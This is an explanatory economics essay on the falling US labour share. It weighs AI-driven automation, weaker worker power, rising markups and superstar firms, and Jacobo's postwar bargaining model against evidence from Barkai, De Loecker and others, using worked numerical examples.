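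The labour share was steady in 2024, when AI use was already spreading and output per hour grew by 3.0%. In nonfinancial corporations, it was 1.0% higher at the end of that year than a year before, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector*, and did not fall below its year-earlier level until the second quarter of 2025. AI systems became much more capable over the following year, so the timing of the second step does not rule them out as a cause. But if they had replaced many workers at a large saving, productivity growth should have sped up, and it slowed. However, "so-so" automation could lower the labour share without raising productivity much.

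Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947. Daco attributes the gains to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, and argues that they largely predate the AI boom. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, suggests that rising output with nearly flat hours may be an early sign of AI's effect, although 70% of the economists it surveyed expect AI to give productivity only a modest to moderate boost over the next three years. The best recent evidence for such an effect is the third quarter of 2026, when output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% and hourly pay at 2.9%, while inflation was much lower than in the spring. However, quarterly productivity figures are volatile, and the Bureau often revises them.

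Studies of employment find effects on particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from a large payroll company and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not lose jobs. In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but some evidence that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in exposed occupations up to 2024.

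Even the largest of these effects would barely change the labour share. Suppose young workers in the most exposed jobs receive 2% of all pay. If 13% of them lose their jobs and find no other work, total pay falls by about 0.3%, which lowers the labour share by less than 0.2 percentage points. A larger effect would have to come from lower pay for the many exposed workers who keep their jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay.

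Barr's 2026 speeches are consistent with this evidence. In February, according to investingLive, he saw little sign that AI was driving up unemployment. But one of the three scenarios he set out that month included a large population of "unemployable" workers (Gioino 2026, *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*). In July, he again found little evidence of job losses across the economy, but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations (Barr 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

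By November Barr was speaking directly about the labour share. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports his view that the decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep in the past year. He said changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline, but a downward trend remains after adjustments. He named technology, industries dominated by fewer companies and weaker bargaining power as possible causes, and discussed AI mainly as something that could change the distribution of income in future.

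### Selling AI equipment and replacing workers

AI can raise profits without replacing workers, because the companies that sell the equipment profit first. Baker's figures show where profits grew between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026.

| Industry | Growth in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronic products | 303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
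| Retail | 111% |
| Food processing | 48% |
| GDP at current prices, for comparison | 54% |

Makers of computers and electronics sell the equipment for AI, and the information industry includes software and internet companies. But profits also grew quickly in oil, drugs and retail, where AI is probably not the main cause. The percentages do not show how much each industry added to the national total, since an industry that earned little in 2019 can multiply its profits without changing the total much.

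Suppose an American company sells a server for 100, after paying a foreign factory 30 and its own staff 10. It adds 70 to GDP and makes a profit of 60, so its labour share is 14%. If 1% of business output shifts to companies like this one, a national labour share of 54% falls by 0.4 percentage points, even if pay is unchanged in every other firm.

The accounts also record the seller's profit before the buyer bears most of the cost. If the buyer writes the server off over five years, the buyer's profit falls by 20 in the first year. Total profits then rise by 40, although the server may not have earned anything yet. In each of the next four years, the buyer has to earn another 20 from it to break even. An investment boom can therefore raise profits for a while even if the investment turns out badly.

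Imports limit this effect. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. When a company buys a complete server from abroad, imports rise by as much as investment, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP and creates no profit for an American manufacturer.

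Profits from replacing workers with AI would appear at the firms that buy it. A bank that used AI to do half its call centre's work would have a smaller payroll for the same output, so its labour share would fall and its output per hour would rise. Daco says AI's effect so far has been further concentration. The Productivity Institute, a British research centre, described AI adoption as still limited in late 2025, though rising among large firms. AI is therefore more likely to have affected the national shares by 2026 through its sellers' profits than by replacing workers.

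### Evidence that would settle the question

To attribute the fall in the labour share since 2020 to AI replacing workers, economists would have to show that labour shares fell most in the industries that use AI heavily, and that output per hour rose there while pay or hours fell in jobs exposed to AI. A rising national capital-output ratio would no longer be enough, because data centres raise it whether or not they replace anyone. Economists would need the ratio in the industries that buy AI services, counting the equipment those industries rent.

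If weaker worker power caused the decline, labour's share should have fallen about as much in industries that use little AI as in those that use more, and less where contracts protect pay from inflation. This explanation must also account for why the share started falling again in 2025, when union density had barely changed. Weak hiring is the best candidate. If weak hiring is the cause, labour's share should recover when job openings and quits rise, as both did in September 2026.

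If the oil shock caused most of the latest fall, pay should catch up with prices over the next year or two and the labour share should return to about 54.5%. After the inflation of 2021 and 2022, real pay started growing again, but by 2024 it was only keeping pace with productivity, and the labour share stayed more than 2 points below its pre-pandemic level.

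## Rising markups and large firms as a third explanation

The record profits of 2026 could come from firms' power over their customers as well as from automation or weaker worker power. A firm with few rivals can charge a higher markup over its costs. In Blanchard and Giavazzi's model, new firms compete the extra profits away and restore the labour share. Rising markups could explain why this has not happened.

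### How a markup divides income

A hypothetical firm's product costs 100 to make, 65 for labour and 35 for capital. The capital cost covers 15 of wear on machines worth 200 and a normal return of 20. Competition keeps the price at 110 until a rival closes, and the firm then raises it to 120.

| | Markup of 1.10 | Markup of 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 59.1% | 54.2% |
| Cost of capital, as a share of income | 31.8% | 29.2% |
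| Pure profit share | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Rate of profit, after wear, before interest and tax | 15% | 20% |
| Capital-output ratio | 1.82 | 1.67 |

The firm has bought no new machines, and its workers still earn 65 per unit. Their share falls because the price has risen:

labour share = labour's share of costs ÷ markup

If every firm does the same, the 65 buys about 8% less. The cost of capital also falls as a share of income, whereas automation raises that share.

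### Pure profit and the cost of capital

Companies own most of their buildings and machines, so their accounts do not separate the cost of capital from pure profit. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, estimated what American nonfinancial corporations would have paid each year to lease their capital. Leaving taxes aside, the calculation for each type of capital is

yearly cost per dollar of capital = cost of funds + depreciation − expected rise in the asset's price

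The cost of funds is an average of the interest rate on company debt and the return shareholders require. Barkai sets the latter at 5 percentage points above the yield on ten-year government bonds. In one of Barkai's examples, a firm has an office worth $880,000, which costs 5% a year, and laptops worth $70,000, which cost 41% a year because they lose value quickly. Its capital therefore costs $72,700 a year. If its value added is $500,000 and it pays its employees $360,000, its pure profit is $67,300, or 13% of value added.

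The results for all nonfinancial corporations, read from straight lines fitted to the yearly figures, are as follows.

| | 1984 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of funds | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Yearly cost per dollar of capital | 18.9% | 13.3% |
| Cost of capital, as a share of gross value added | 32% | 25% |
| Pure profit share, before corporate income tax | −5.6% | 7.9% |

The labour share fell by 11% of its level over the same period. The pure profit share therefore rose by 13.5 percentage points, worth about $14,600 per employee in 2014. Roughly half of that gain came from cheaper capital and half from labour's smaller share.

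These figures fit poorly with the automation explanation. For every dollar of pay, firms spent 49 cents on capital in 1984 and only 42 cents in 2014. To keep capital's share at 32% as its yearly cost fell, firms would have had to raise the capital-output ratio by 42%. Barkai's numbers imply a rise of about 11%. Cheaper capital can lower capital's share if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, but it should then have raised labour's share.

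The size of the increase depends on the assumed cost of funds, however. In a variant that sets shareholders' required return at 5 points above the one-year government rate, the pure profit share rises by 15.4 points. The rise would be 10 points if that risk premium had grown by 3 points over the thirty years, and 20.8 points if it had fallen by 3. Barkai cites several studies that find a flat or falling premium, which would make the main estimate too low.

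The starting year is a bigger problem. Barkai's series begins in the early 1980s, when exceptionally high interest rates raised the calculated cost of capital and so lowered pure profit. The pure loss in 1984 looks suspicious, since investors would not keep funding businesses that they expected to earn less than their cost of capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman carried the calculation further back and found that pure profit was higher in the 1960s and 1970s than in recent years, and that it moved closely in the opposite direction to interest rates. Grossman and Oberfield quote Matthew Rognlie as saying that such swings "defy the structural explanations" for markups, such as concentration.

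Karabarbounis and Neiman concluded that the assumed cost of capital is probably wrong, and that firms' true cost did not follow bond yields. In Barkai's defence, profits fell before 1980 on almost every measure, and Barkai and Benzell's longer series shows the same fall in pure profit. But this changes the claim to one that pure profit fell for decades and then recovered, so an explanation that covers only the recovery is incomplete.

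Part of the measured pure profit could be a return on capital that the national accounts miss, such as brands, staff training and a firm's way of organising work. Barkai added existing estimates of these assets and found that they explain only 1 point of the 13.5-point rise. One reason is that the cost of funds fell for these assets too, so their total cost grows relative to output only if firms accumulate them very quickly. Barkai also tried a wide range of hypothetical amounts and found that explaining even half of the rise would require missing assets worth at least $22 trillion in 2014, over 50% more than all the buildings, equipment, software and research in the accounts. These assets would also have to lose no more than 10% of their value each year, although recorded software and research lose about 22%. Missing capital is therefore a much weaker objection than the choice of interest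 rate.

### Estimating markups firm by firm

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, avoided the cost of capital by estimating markups from the inputs that firms can adjust within a year. They used the accounts of American companies listed on the stock market from 1955 to 2016, which employed 29% of private-sector workers in 2000. Their formula is

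markup = output elasticity × (sales ÷ spending on variable inputs)

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1% more variable inputs. If it is 0.85 and a firm spends $70 on materials and production workers for every $100 of sales, the markup is 0.85 × 100/70 = 1.21. If that spending drops to $53, the markup rises to 1.60.

De Loecker and colleagues find that the average markup, weighted by sales, fell from 1.34 in the 1960s to 1.21 in 1980 and then rose to 1.61 in 2016. The median did not change, but the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two thirds of the increase in the average came from sales moving to firms with high markups. Pure profit, after subtracting overhead and the cost of capital, rose from about 1% to 8% of sales.

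James Traina objected that the variable inputs leave out marketing and management, which have become a larger part of companies' costs. When Traina included them, the markup rose much less. De Loecker and colleagues calculate that it rises from 1.08 to 1.18 on this measure. They reply that this version measures profitability, and that profits rose even after deducting overhead. When they treat overhead as an input to production, the markup still rises, but by 30 points instead of 40. Traina's objection matters for the labour share because overhead includes salaries. If a retailer spends less on stock and more on programmers, its measured markup rises, but much of the money still goes to employees.

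Susanto Basu objected that a markup of 1.61 implies far more profit than companies earn. De Loecker and colleagues calculate that, without fixed costs, profit would be 38% of sales, nearly five times the 8% they found. They answer that overhead accounts for much of the difference, and that averaging firms' markups overstates the markup of the whole economy. Suppose two firms each sell 100, one at a cost of 90 and the other at a cost of 45. Ignoring the elasticity, their markups are 1.11 and 2.22, which average 1.67. But together they sell 200 at a cost of 135, a markup of only 1.48. With both corrections, the predicted profit for 2016 falls from 38% to 5% of sales.

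This answer keeps the estimates valid but makes the headline figure a poor guide to the national labour share, which depends on total pay and total income. The combined markup is the right measure for that purpose, and it rose only half as much, from about 1.15 to 1.35.

The direct evidence on pay is also limited, and it shows a smaller effect than the theory implies. Fewer than a tenth of the yearly company records include total pay. If a firm's technology stays the same, a 10% higher markup should reduce its labour share by about 9%, but the reduction among the firms in the sample was 2 to 2.4%.

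Technology can also produce a false rise in measured markups. De Loecker and colleagues let the output elasticity differ between sectors and years, but not between firms in the same sector. Suppose a large firm with sales of 100 automates, cutting its variable spending from 70 to 60 and spending 10 more on machines. Its true markup is still 1.21, because variable inputs now contribute less to output, but a researcher who keeps using the sector's elasticity of 0.85 will calculate 1.42. Grossman and Oberfield raise this problem in general terms. It is serious here because large firms adopt automation more readily than small ones.

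### Superstar firms

The average national markup can rise even if no firm raises its own, because high-markup firms can gain market share. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, start from the observation that the most productive firms in an industry, the "superstars", tend to be large, with high markups and low labour shares. Suppose the labour share is 40% at superstars and 70% at other firms. If superstars produce a fifth of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share is 64%. If they grow to produce two fifths, it falls to 58%.

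More competition can cause this shift. If customers start comparing prices online, the cheapest producers win sales from the rest. Each firm may have to lower its markup, which raises its labour share, but the overall labour share can still fall because sales move to low-cost firms, which have lower labour shares. Autor and colleagues prove that this fall occurs only if a few firms are far more productive than the rest.

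"The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" tests the theory with the US Economic Census, which covers nearly all workplaces in most industries every five years. Between 1982 and 2012, sales became more concentrated in all six sectors studied. The four largest firms' share of sales rose every five years by about 2.3 percentage points in the average retail industry and by 1 point in manufacturing. Labour's share fell more in industries that became more concentrated, and most of the overall fall came from business moving to firms with lower labour shares. Amazon's spread across many industries is unusual, because the leading firm in a typical industry was active in 13 others in 1982 but fewer than 9 in 2012.

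The link between concentration and labour's falling share is well established, but it is small in manufacturing, where it matters most. There, a 10-point rise in the top four firms' market share went with an extra fall of 1.5 points in payroll as a share of value added. At that rate, the actual rise of 1 point per five years explains 0.15 points of a fall that averaged 2.2 points.

Barkai found a similar pattern across 750 industries between 1997 and 2012. Rising concentration predicts a fall of 0.84 points in payroll as a share of sales, close to the actual fall of 0.81, but a version in percentage changes accounts for only 33 to 40% of the fall. The match also disappears when the industries are split by whether they face foreign competition. In those that do, payroll's share fell by 2.3 points, but concentration predicts a fall of only 0.18. In the others, it fell by 0.48 points, and concentration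 predicts 1.04. The shortfall in the first group is a large gap in the evidence, since manufacturing produced about two thirds of the national decline from 1987 to 2011.

Rising national concentration may not mean less competition. When a chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, national concentration rises while customers gain a choice. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that local concentration had fallen in many industries as national concentration rose. Lanier Benkard and colleagues grouped products by what buyers see as alternatives, as competition authorities do, and found that concentration had fallen since 1994. According to Mary Amiti and Sebastian Heise, concentration in manufacturing has been flat or falling once imports are counted.

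### Power over customers or power over workers

The firm in the first example could also have reached a labour share of 54.2% by keeping its price at 110 and cutting pay from 65 to 59.6. Either way, workers receive less of what they produce, and the data on pay and output are the same.

In principle, the cost of capital as a share of income can show whether a firm has raised its price or cut pay. The share falls to 29.2% if the firm raises its price but stays at 31.8% if it cuts pay. However, this 2.6-point difference is too small to detect when the assumed risk premium can move the estimate of pure profit by 5 points.

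Firm-level markups have the same weakness. Wages are part of variable spending, so a firm that pays its workers less appears to have a higher markup. De Loecker and colleagues rule this out by assuming that firms take wages as given.

Many firms can pay less without losing all their workers, an ability economists call wage-setting power, or monopsony. The strength of this power depends on how many workers leave when pay falls. If a 1% wage cut costs a firm 3% of its workers, the most profitable wage is 75% of what an additional worker brings in. If the firm loses only 2%, because there are few other employers or because non-compete clauses keep workers from joining them, the most profitable wage is 67%. Unions and minimum wages counteract this power, so their decline can lower pay even if employers become no more dominant.

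Economists can try to distinguish firms' power over customers from their power over workers by estimating each firm's markup twice, once from its materials and once from its labour. Power over customers raises both estimates, but power over workers raises only the labour-based one. In manufacturing, De Loecker and colleagues find that the two estimates move together, which suggests power over customers. Devesh Raval, using other data, finds that they move in opposite directions over time. Differences in technology between firms could also make the estimates diverge, so the method has not settled the question.

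Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein used this comparison in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022). They estimated that workers in the average American factory receive 65 cents of each additional dollar they bring in. For manufacturing as a whole, the gap between what workers bring in and what they receive narrowed between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, then widened sharply. Employers' wage-setting power could therefore have contributed to the steep fall in the labour share after 2000, but it does not explain why profits recovered in the 1980s. Most studies find that local labour markets have become less concentrated, so a shortage of employers probably did not cause the later widening.

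Stansbury and Summers reject markups as the main cause because inflation and unemployment both fell. That argument works if firms simply raised their prices, but it is weaker if their costs fell. If the firm in the example cuts its costs from 100 to 91.7 and keeps charging 110, its markup also rises to 1.20, with no inflation and no loss of sales. Sharat Ganapati's *Growing Oligopolies, Prices, Output, and Productivity* (2021) suggests that this is common. In industries that became more concentrated between 1972 and 2012, productivity and output grew faster, prices did not rise more than elsewhere, and labour's share of revenue fell.

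The market-power explanation fits the decades before 1980 less well. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in the 2010s, and that the share rose for most of the century. Yet profits shrank from the mid-1960s to 1980, and the average markup estimated by De Loecker and colleagues fell. Jacobo notes that markups fit the trend in concentration only after the early 1980s, but fit worker power throughout the postwar period. The fit with worker power is not fully independent evidence, because Jacobo infers worker power from a model that also has to match profitability. The poor fit with concentration before the 1980s does not depend on that model, and it means that growing concentration did not by itself protect profits.

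### Did technology create the superstars?

Autor and colleagues think technology or globalisation is more likely than weak competition policy to have created superstar firms. Software is expensive to develop but cheap to use again, so it favours companies that can spread the cost over many sales. Walmart, for example, built stock-tracking systems that smaller retailers could hardly have afforded. Productivity and innovation also grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. Concentration followed similar trends in Europe, where the authorities have been tougher on large firms.

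Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon instead blame weaker enforcement of competition law, and point out that leading firms have invested less as competition declined. Barkai also favours declining competition as the explanation, partly because the link between concentration and the labour share remains when research-intensive industries are excluded. That is only modest evidence against technology, since Walmart, which is not in a research-intensive industry, owed its advantage to software. A firm can also win its position with better technology and then keep it by buying rivals, so both causes can apply in turn.

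Grossman and Oberfield call the choice between technology and market power a potential "false dichotomy", because technology that favours large firms also gives them more market power. Studies that attribute part of the decline to technology and part to markups may therefore count the same change twice. Technology that favours large firms still differs from automation, because a superstar firm can lower the national labour share without replacing any worker with a machine, by taking customers from firms that pay a larger share of their income to workers.

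Who receives the profits from market power depends partly on whether workers can bargain for a share. In the early 1960s General Motors sold about half of all new cars in the United States, and the United Auto Workers bargained for a share of the proceeds. Workers at many of today's superstar firms have no union to do this for them.

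## One model of the postwar economy that contains both causes

Two papers by Jacobo put automation and labour institutions into a single model of the US economy since about 1950. This reduces the risk of attributing one cause's effects to another, which can easily happen when each is studied alone. Jacobo lets both change over time, then only automation, then only institutions, and compares each version with the historical record of profits, the labour share, unemployment and investment.

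Jacobo studied under Anwar Shaikh, who estimated the net social wage. The model combines modern labour economics with the classical economists' view that profit is a surplus.

### Profit as a surplus

The model is familiar except for its treatment of profit. Either workers or machines do each task, firms advertise vacancies, and workers and firms bargain over wages. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it are unemployed until they find another job.

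Economists normally count a normal return on capital as a cost, as Barkai does when calculating pure profit. Jacobo counts only wages and wear as costs, so the surplus includes interest, the normal return and any pure profit. The furniture maker from the first section has wages of 600, wear of 120 and a surplus of 280:

return over costs = surplus ÷ (wages + wear) = 280 ÷ 720 = 39%

Jacobo calls this ratio the rate of return of capital. It differs from the rate of profit, which is 14% for the same firm. Jacobo's objection that automation cannot explain rising returns is about the return over costs, so it conflicts less with Moll and colleagues' results than it seems.

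This view of profit draws on an argument by the Italian economist Piero Sraffa. Machines are products too, so the price of a sanding machine includes its maker's profit. Nobody can therefore work out what machines cost without already knowing how much profit firms make. Jacobo's price equations have four unknowns but only three independent equations. Wage bargaining supplies the fourth, because profit is what remains once workers and firms have agreed on wages.

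Textbook growth models complete the equations with the return that savers require instead of with bargaining, so profit depends on saving and interest rates. Sraffa's argument shows that technology alone cannot determine profit, but it doesn't show that worker power does. By using bargaining, Jacobo also leaves out falling interest rates as a possible cause of the changes since 1980. The 2022 paper leaves the role of interest for future research.

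Worker power in that paper depends on how long each side can wait for a deal. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that employers could hold out for a year or two in a dispute, while many workers could not last a week without pay. In the model, unions, minimum wages and unemployment benefits make workers more patient, while outsourcing and lower taxes on top incomes make them less patient relative to employers.

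Patience in the model stands for everything that affects bargaining, because taken literally it would make workers implausibly impatient. Jacobo calculates that worker power could not have exceeded about 0.12 around 1980 without making growth impossible. Even at that limit, the formula implies that workers value a dollar next month at only about 80 cents today, if employers don't discount the future at all. Nobody has measured this patience directly.

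### How the 2022 experiment works

Jacobo sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.6, in line with most published estimates. Cheaper machines therefore cannot lower the labour share unless they take over new tasks. Output per worker grows by 2% a year, and a tenth of the capital stock wears out each year.

The data cover American industries from 1947 to 2016 and come from an account that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compile together. Jacobo leaves out finance, insurance and property, education and health, and most professional and business services, because statisticians partly estimate the output of these industries instead of observing it in sales. For example, they calculate a bank's output from the gap between the interest rates it charges and those it pays.

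Jacobo fits the model to periods of about five years around 1950, 1963, 1980, 1998 and 2010. For each period, Jacobo adjusts the proportion of tasks that workers do and workers' patience to match two figures from the data: the return over costs and wear as a share of value added. Data on unemployment benefits determine another part of workers' outside option.

Jacobo then changes one cause at a time. To test whether automation explains what happened between about 1980 and the late 1990s, for example, Jacobo gives the model the automation of 1996–2001 and keeps everything else as it was in 1978–83.

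To illustrate the method, suppose the furniture maker's wear rises from 12% to 14% of value added and its surplus from 28% to 32%, as in the last column below. The two middle columns show the effect of each cause alone, using Jacobo's long-run equations. They assume that automation does not affect the return over costs, which Jacobo considers roughly true.

| | Start | Weaker worker power alone | More automation alone | Both |
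|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 56.4% | 57.5% | 54% |
| Wear, as a share of value added | 12% | 11.6% | 14.5% | 14% |
| Surplus, before interest and tax | 28% | 32% | 28% | 32% |
| Return over costs | 39% | 47% | 39% | 47% |
| Capital-output ratio | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Rate of profit, before interest and tax | 14% | 16.6% | 11.6% | 13.7% |

Weaker worker power and automation each lower the labour share. Only weaker worker power raises the return over costs, and only automation raises the capital-output ratio. When both happen, the rate of profit hardly changes, because owners earn a larger surplus on more capital. In Jacobo's full model, weaker worker power also lowers unemployment, while automation raises it.

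### What each cause explains

Between the 1950s and about 1980, the return over costs fell and unemployment rose. In the model, changes in institutions alone reproduce both trends. Worker power rises during the 1950s as union contracts spread cost-of-living protection, and again after the Great Society, the social programmes that President Johnson launched in the mid-1960s. Automation alone cannot explain these decades, because it would have lowered the labour share and left the return over costs about the same.

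In the model, worker power falls after 1980, the return over costs recovers and unemployment declines, reversing the earlier trends. Jacobo estimates that automation was slow in the 1980s and 1990s, and faster automation would have raised unemployment.

Automation becomes much more important after 2000. Jacobo finds that it can account for a large part of the fall in the labour share from then on, and that it also fits the growing use of capital. Institutional changes alone do not explain that growth. If firms had only gained power over their workers, they would have had less reason to replace them, and depreciation and investment should have fallen as shares of output, but both rose.

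Jacobo's most surprising result is that the rate of profit stayed fairly constant after the 1980s even though the return over costs rose, as the last column of the table shows. Moll and colleagues found instead that the return on US business capital had risen since 1970. The two results cover different industries and starting years, so they may both be right. Jacobo's finding suggests that heavier use of capital accompanied some of the recovery in the profit share since 1980, because a simple transfer from workers to owners would have raised the rate of profit as well.

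Automation and worker power also affect each other in the model, because Zeira's cost rule applies. Jacobo calculates that by 1980 machines would have been cheaper than workers in about twice as many tasks as machines actually did. A lack of suitable technology was therefore holding back automation, so even a modest invention could have displaced many people. On this account, the wage gains of the 1960s and 1970s left the economy more exposed to later technology, although the conservative retrenchment then reduced firms' incentive to automate.

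Jacobo also concludes that if workers become too powerful, profits no longer cover taxes, hiring and the investment needed for growth, while social unrest or populism may follow if workers become too weak. Jacobo calls the range between these extremes a "corridor of economic and political stability".

The upper limit depends on strict assumptions. Firms in the model pay for all investment out of profits and cannot borrow from workers, who save nothing. Employers and other owners pay all the taxes that fund unemployment benefits, whereas Shaikh estimates that workers largely paid for their own benefits. An economy where workers save and help pay for benefits could sustain lower profits. The model therefore shows that a limit could exist, but not that the United States was close to it in the 1970s.

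### How much the model could have got wrong

A good fit is only impressive if the model could have failed. The two figures that Jacobo matches already determine the labour share:

labour share = 1 ÷ (1 + return over costs) − wear as a share of value added

For the furniture maker, this gives 72% − 12% = 60%. The version with both causes must therefore match the labour share, whatever changed it. The versions with one cause are more informative, but they still divide up a decline that the fitting has already built into the model.

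Investment is also a weak test of the model. In the long-run equations, investment is a fixed multiple of wear, so if the two move together in the data, fitting wear almost guarantees the right trend in investment. Jacobo acknowledges that the model underestimates the level of the capital-output ratio, probably because the assumed rate of wear is too high.

Wear is a questionable measure of automation in any case. When the furniture maker switched to equipment that aged quickly, wear rose from 12% to 18.5% of its value added, but machines took over no tasks from workers. The model assumes that capital always wears out at the same rate, so under it the increase would imply that the proportion of tasks done by machines had risen by about half. Firms have been buying more computers and software, which age quickly, so some of the automation that Jacobo infers may be faster ageing of capital.

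Unemployment is a better test of the 2022 version because Jacobo does not adjust the model to match it. The model reproduces the rise in unemployment before 1980 and the fall afterwards, along with the changes in vacancies per unemployed person. This match is the strongest evidence that worker power was involved, since rising markups should have raised unemployment as profits recovered.

The choice of years makes that evidence look stronger than it is. Official unemployment fell about 3 points, from an average of 7.7% in 1978–83, which includes a deep recession, to 4.6% in the boom of 1996–2001. Between 1979 and 1999, both good years, it fell only 1.6 points, partly because the workforce aged. Jacobo's method treats each period as a lasting equilibrium. High interest rates caused much of the unemployment of the early 1980s, but the model has no central bank or recessions, so it attributes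 that unemployment to other causes.

The model also needs implausibly high hiring costs. In it, keeping a vacancy open for a month costs on average 4.7 times what a worker produces in a month, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 times in six standard models that Jacobo reviews. José Silva and Manuel Toledo estimated that recruiting someone costs only about 14% of a quarter's pay.

Hiring costs have to be very high in this model because Jacobo counts the normal return on capital as part of the profit from a job. In search theory, firms create jobs until hiring costs use up that profit, so with lower costs they would create many more jobs.

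Jacobo replies that the usual hiring costs imply a return over costs of only about 1 to 9%, too little for owners to pay taxes, hire workers and still have something to live on. Other models avoid the problem by assuming that all households share ownership of capital. The criticism of those models is fair, but it does not make the higher hiring costs realistic. The direction of the change in unemployment is therefore more credible than its size.

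Corporate saving provides another test of the model. If growth is steady and profits are high, firms need to keep a smaller share of their profits to pay for investment. American corporations kept a growing share of after-tax profits before the 1980s and a shrinking share afterwards, as the model predicts. But Jacobo compares only the trend, because the model's saving rate is generally too high. Shareholders' growing demands for dividends could also explain the later fall.

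### Lost worker power or higher markups?

Jacobo leaves markups out of the 2022 model because they are hard to distinguish from a loss of worker power, and because Jacobo regards a rising markup as something to explain rather than assume.

The difficulty affects the model's results. In the previous section's example, a firm whose wages and wear come to 80 raises its price from 110 to 120. Jacobo's return over costs would rise from 37.5% to 50%, and the fitted model would show a loss of worker power, although only the firm's power over its customers changed.

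Jacobo recognises a similar problem in models of automation, warning in an appendix to the 2022 paper that economists who rely on a production function alone may mistake a loss of worker power for automation. Jacobo suggests counting a change as automation only if unemployment and the capital-output ratio rise and wages fall relative to their trend. This test works when only automation is changing. After 1980, however, weaker worker power could have lowered unemployment while automation was raising it, so the test cannot separate the two.

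### Choosing the industries and the data

Jacobo finds that the labour share of the included industries falls clearly from the early 1980s, whereas many broader measures fall clearly only after 2000. Excluding the other industries therefore puts the decline closer in time to the conservative retrenchment, which makes the institutional explanation look better.

Health, education and professional services had the opposite trend. Jacobo groups most of them together and finds that their labour share rose from about 40% in 1950 to about 90% since the 1990s. Leaving out banks and property is reasonable because much of their output is estimated. That reason applies less to hospitals and law firms, which bill for most of what they do. They also employ a growing part of the workforce, so results that exclude them describe a shrinking part of the labour market.

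In the 2023 paper, Jacobo uses more than one source for the labour share. Automation alone matches the labour share in the Penn World Table, a database that makes national accounts comparable across countries, while institutions alone match the BEA-BLS series. An economist who looked only at the labour share could therefore use the model to support either explanation, depending on the source.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. A labour share that stays fairly steady until 2000 fits the automation explanation, since Jacobo estimates that automation was slow in the 1980s and 1990s, while a share that starts falling around 1980 fits the decline in worker power. Neither source is clearly better. The Penn World Table covers the whole economy, including government and housing, where the labour share is a poor guide to bargaining between workers and firms. The BEA-BLS account has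 the industry detail, but Jacobo admits in the 2022 paper that the account relies on "some sketchy assumptions".

The case for including both causes therefore depends on outcomes other than the labour share. Even where either cause alone can match the labour share, institutions don't explain why firms use more capital, and automation doesn't explain why profits recovered and unemployment fell after 1980.

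### What changed in 2023

In the earlier paper, worker power works only through patience. In the later paper, it also depends on how far firms can make job seekers compete against each other.

Jacobo now calculates automation from the capital-output ratio. This is closer to the theory than calculating it from wear, because automation should raise capital per unit of output. But the model would also count any rise in the ratio caused by low interest rates or offshoring as automation. The finding that automation explains the rise in capital therefore still follows partly from how automation is calculated.

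The new version is built to match actual unemployment, so the match is no longer evidence that the model has the causes right. This removes the best test of the 2022 paper. The model can still show how much unemployment would have changed if only one cause had been at work.

### Comparing the results with history

Both papers compare the inferred changes in worker power with events outside the model. The 2022 paper charts worker power and marks when laws and policies helped or harmed workers. Many of the dates fit, including those of the 1960s expansion of benefits and the 1981 cuts. However, Congress passes so many laws that a historian could find a plausible one near almost any turning point.

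The comparison can be loose, as in the late 1990s. Jacobo attributes a partial recovery in worker power to President Clinton's policies, including a higher minimum wage and a larger Earned Income Tax Credit. But in the bargaining example, the tax credit lowered wages and raised profits. Unemployment was also close to 4%, and low unemployment strengthens workers' position even without new legislation.

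The 2023 paper compares worker power with union membership, the minimum wage and what Jacobo calls the "Communist threat". On this account, employers and governments offered workers better terms during the Cold War because they feared workers might otherwise turn to communism. This plausibly explains some of the postwar compromise. But the communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989, several years after American profits had begun to recover, so their collapse cannot have started the recovery.

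Union membership is a weaker check because it is also an input to the 2023 model. The minimum wage only partly fits the 2022 model. It lost purchasing power in the 1970s, while worker power in the model rises until about 1980. Better benefits and cost-of-living clauses could have made up for the lower real minimum wage, but the comparison cannot show whether they did.

Patents provide a more independent check on automation, since Jacobo does not use them to fit the model. Patent counts and the inferred amount of automation both grew slowly in the 1980s and most of the 1990s, then faster in the 2000s. Because both sped up at about the same time, they are better evidence than two series that rise steadily throughout. But rules that made software easier to patent could have produced some of the later surge in patent counts.

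The best outside check on worker power is Stansbury and Summers's estimate of labour rents, which does not rely on profits. The large fall in those rents supports Jacobo's claim that workers lost power. The timing fits less well, because rents had not yet fallen by 1986, when profits were already recovering. Acemoglu objects that automation can also reduce rents, so the estimate cannot fully separate the two causes either.

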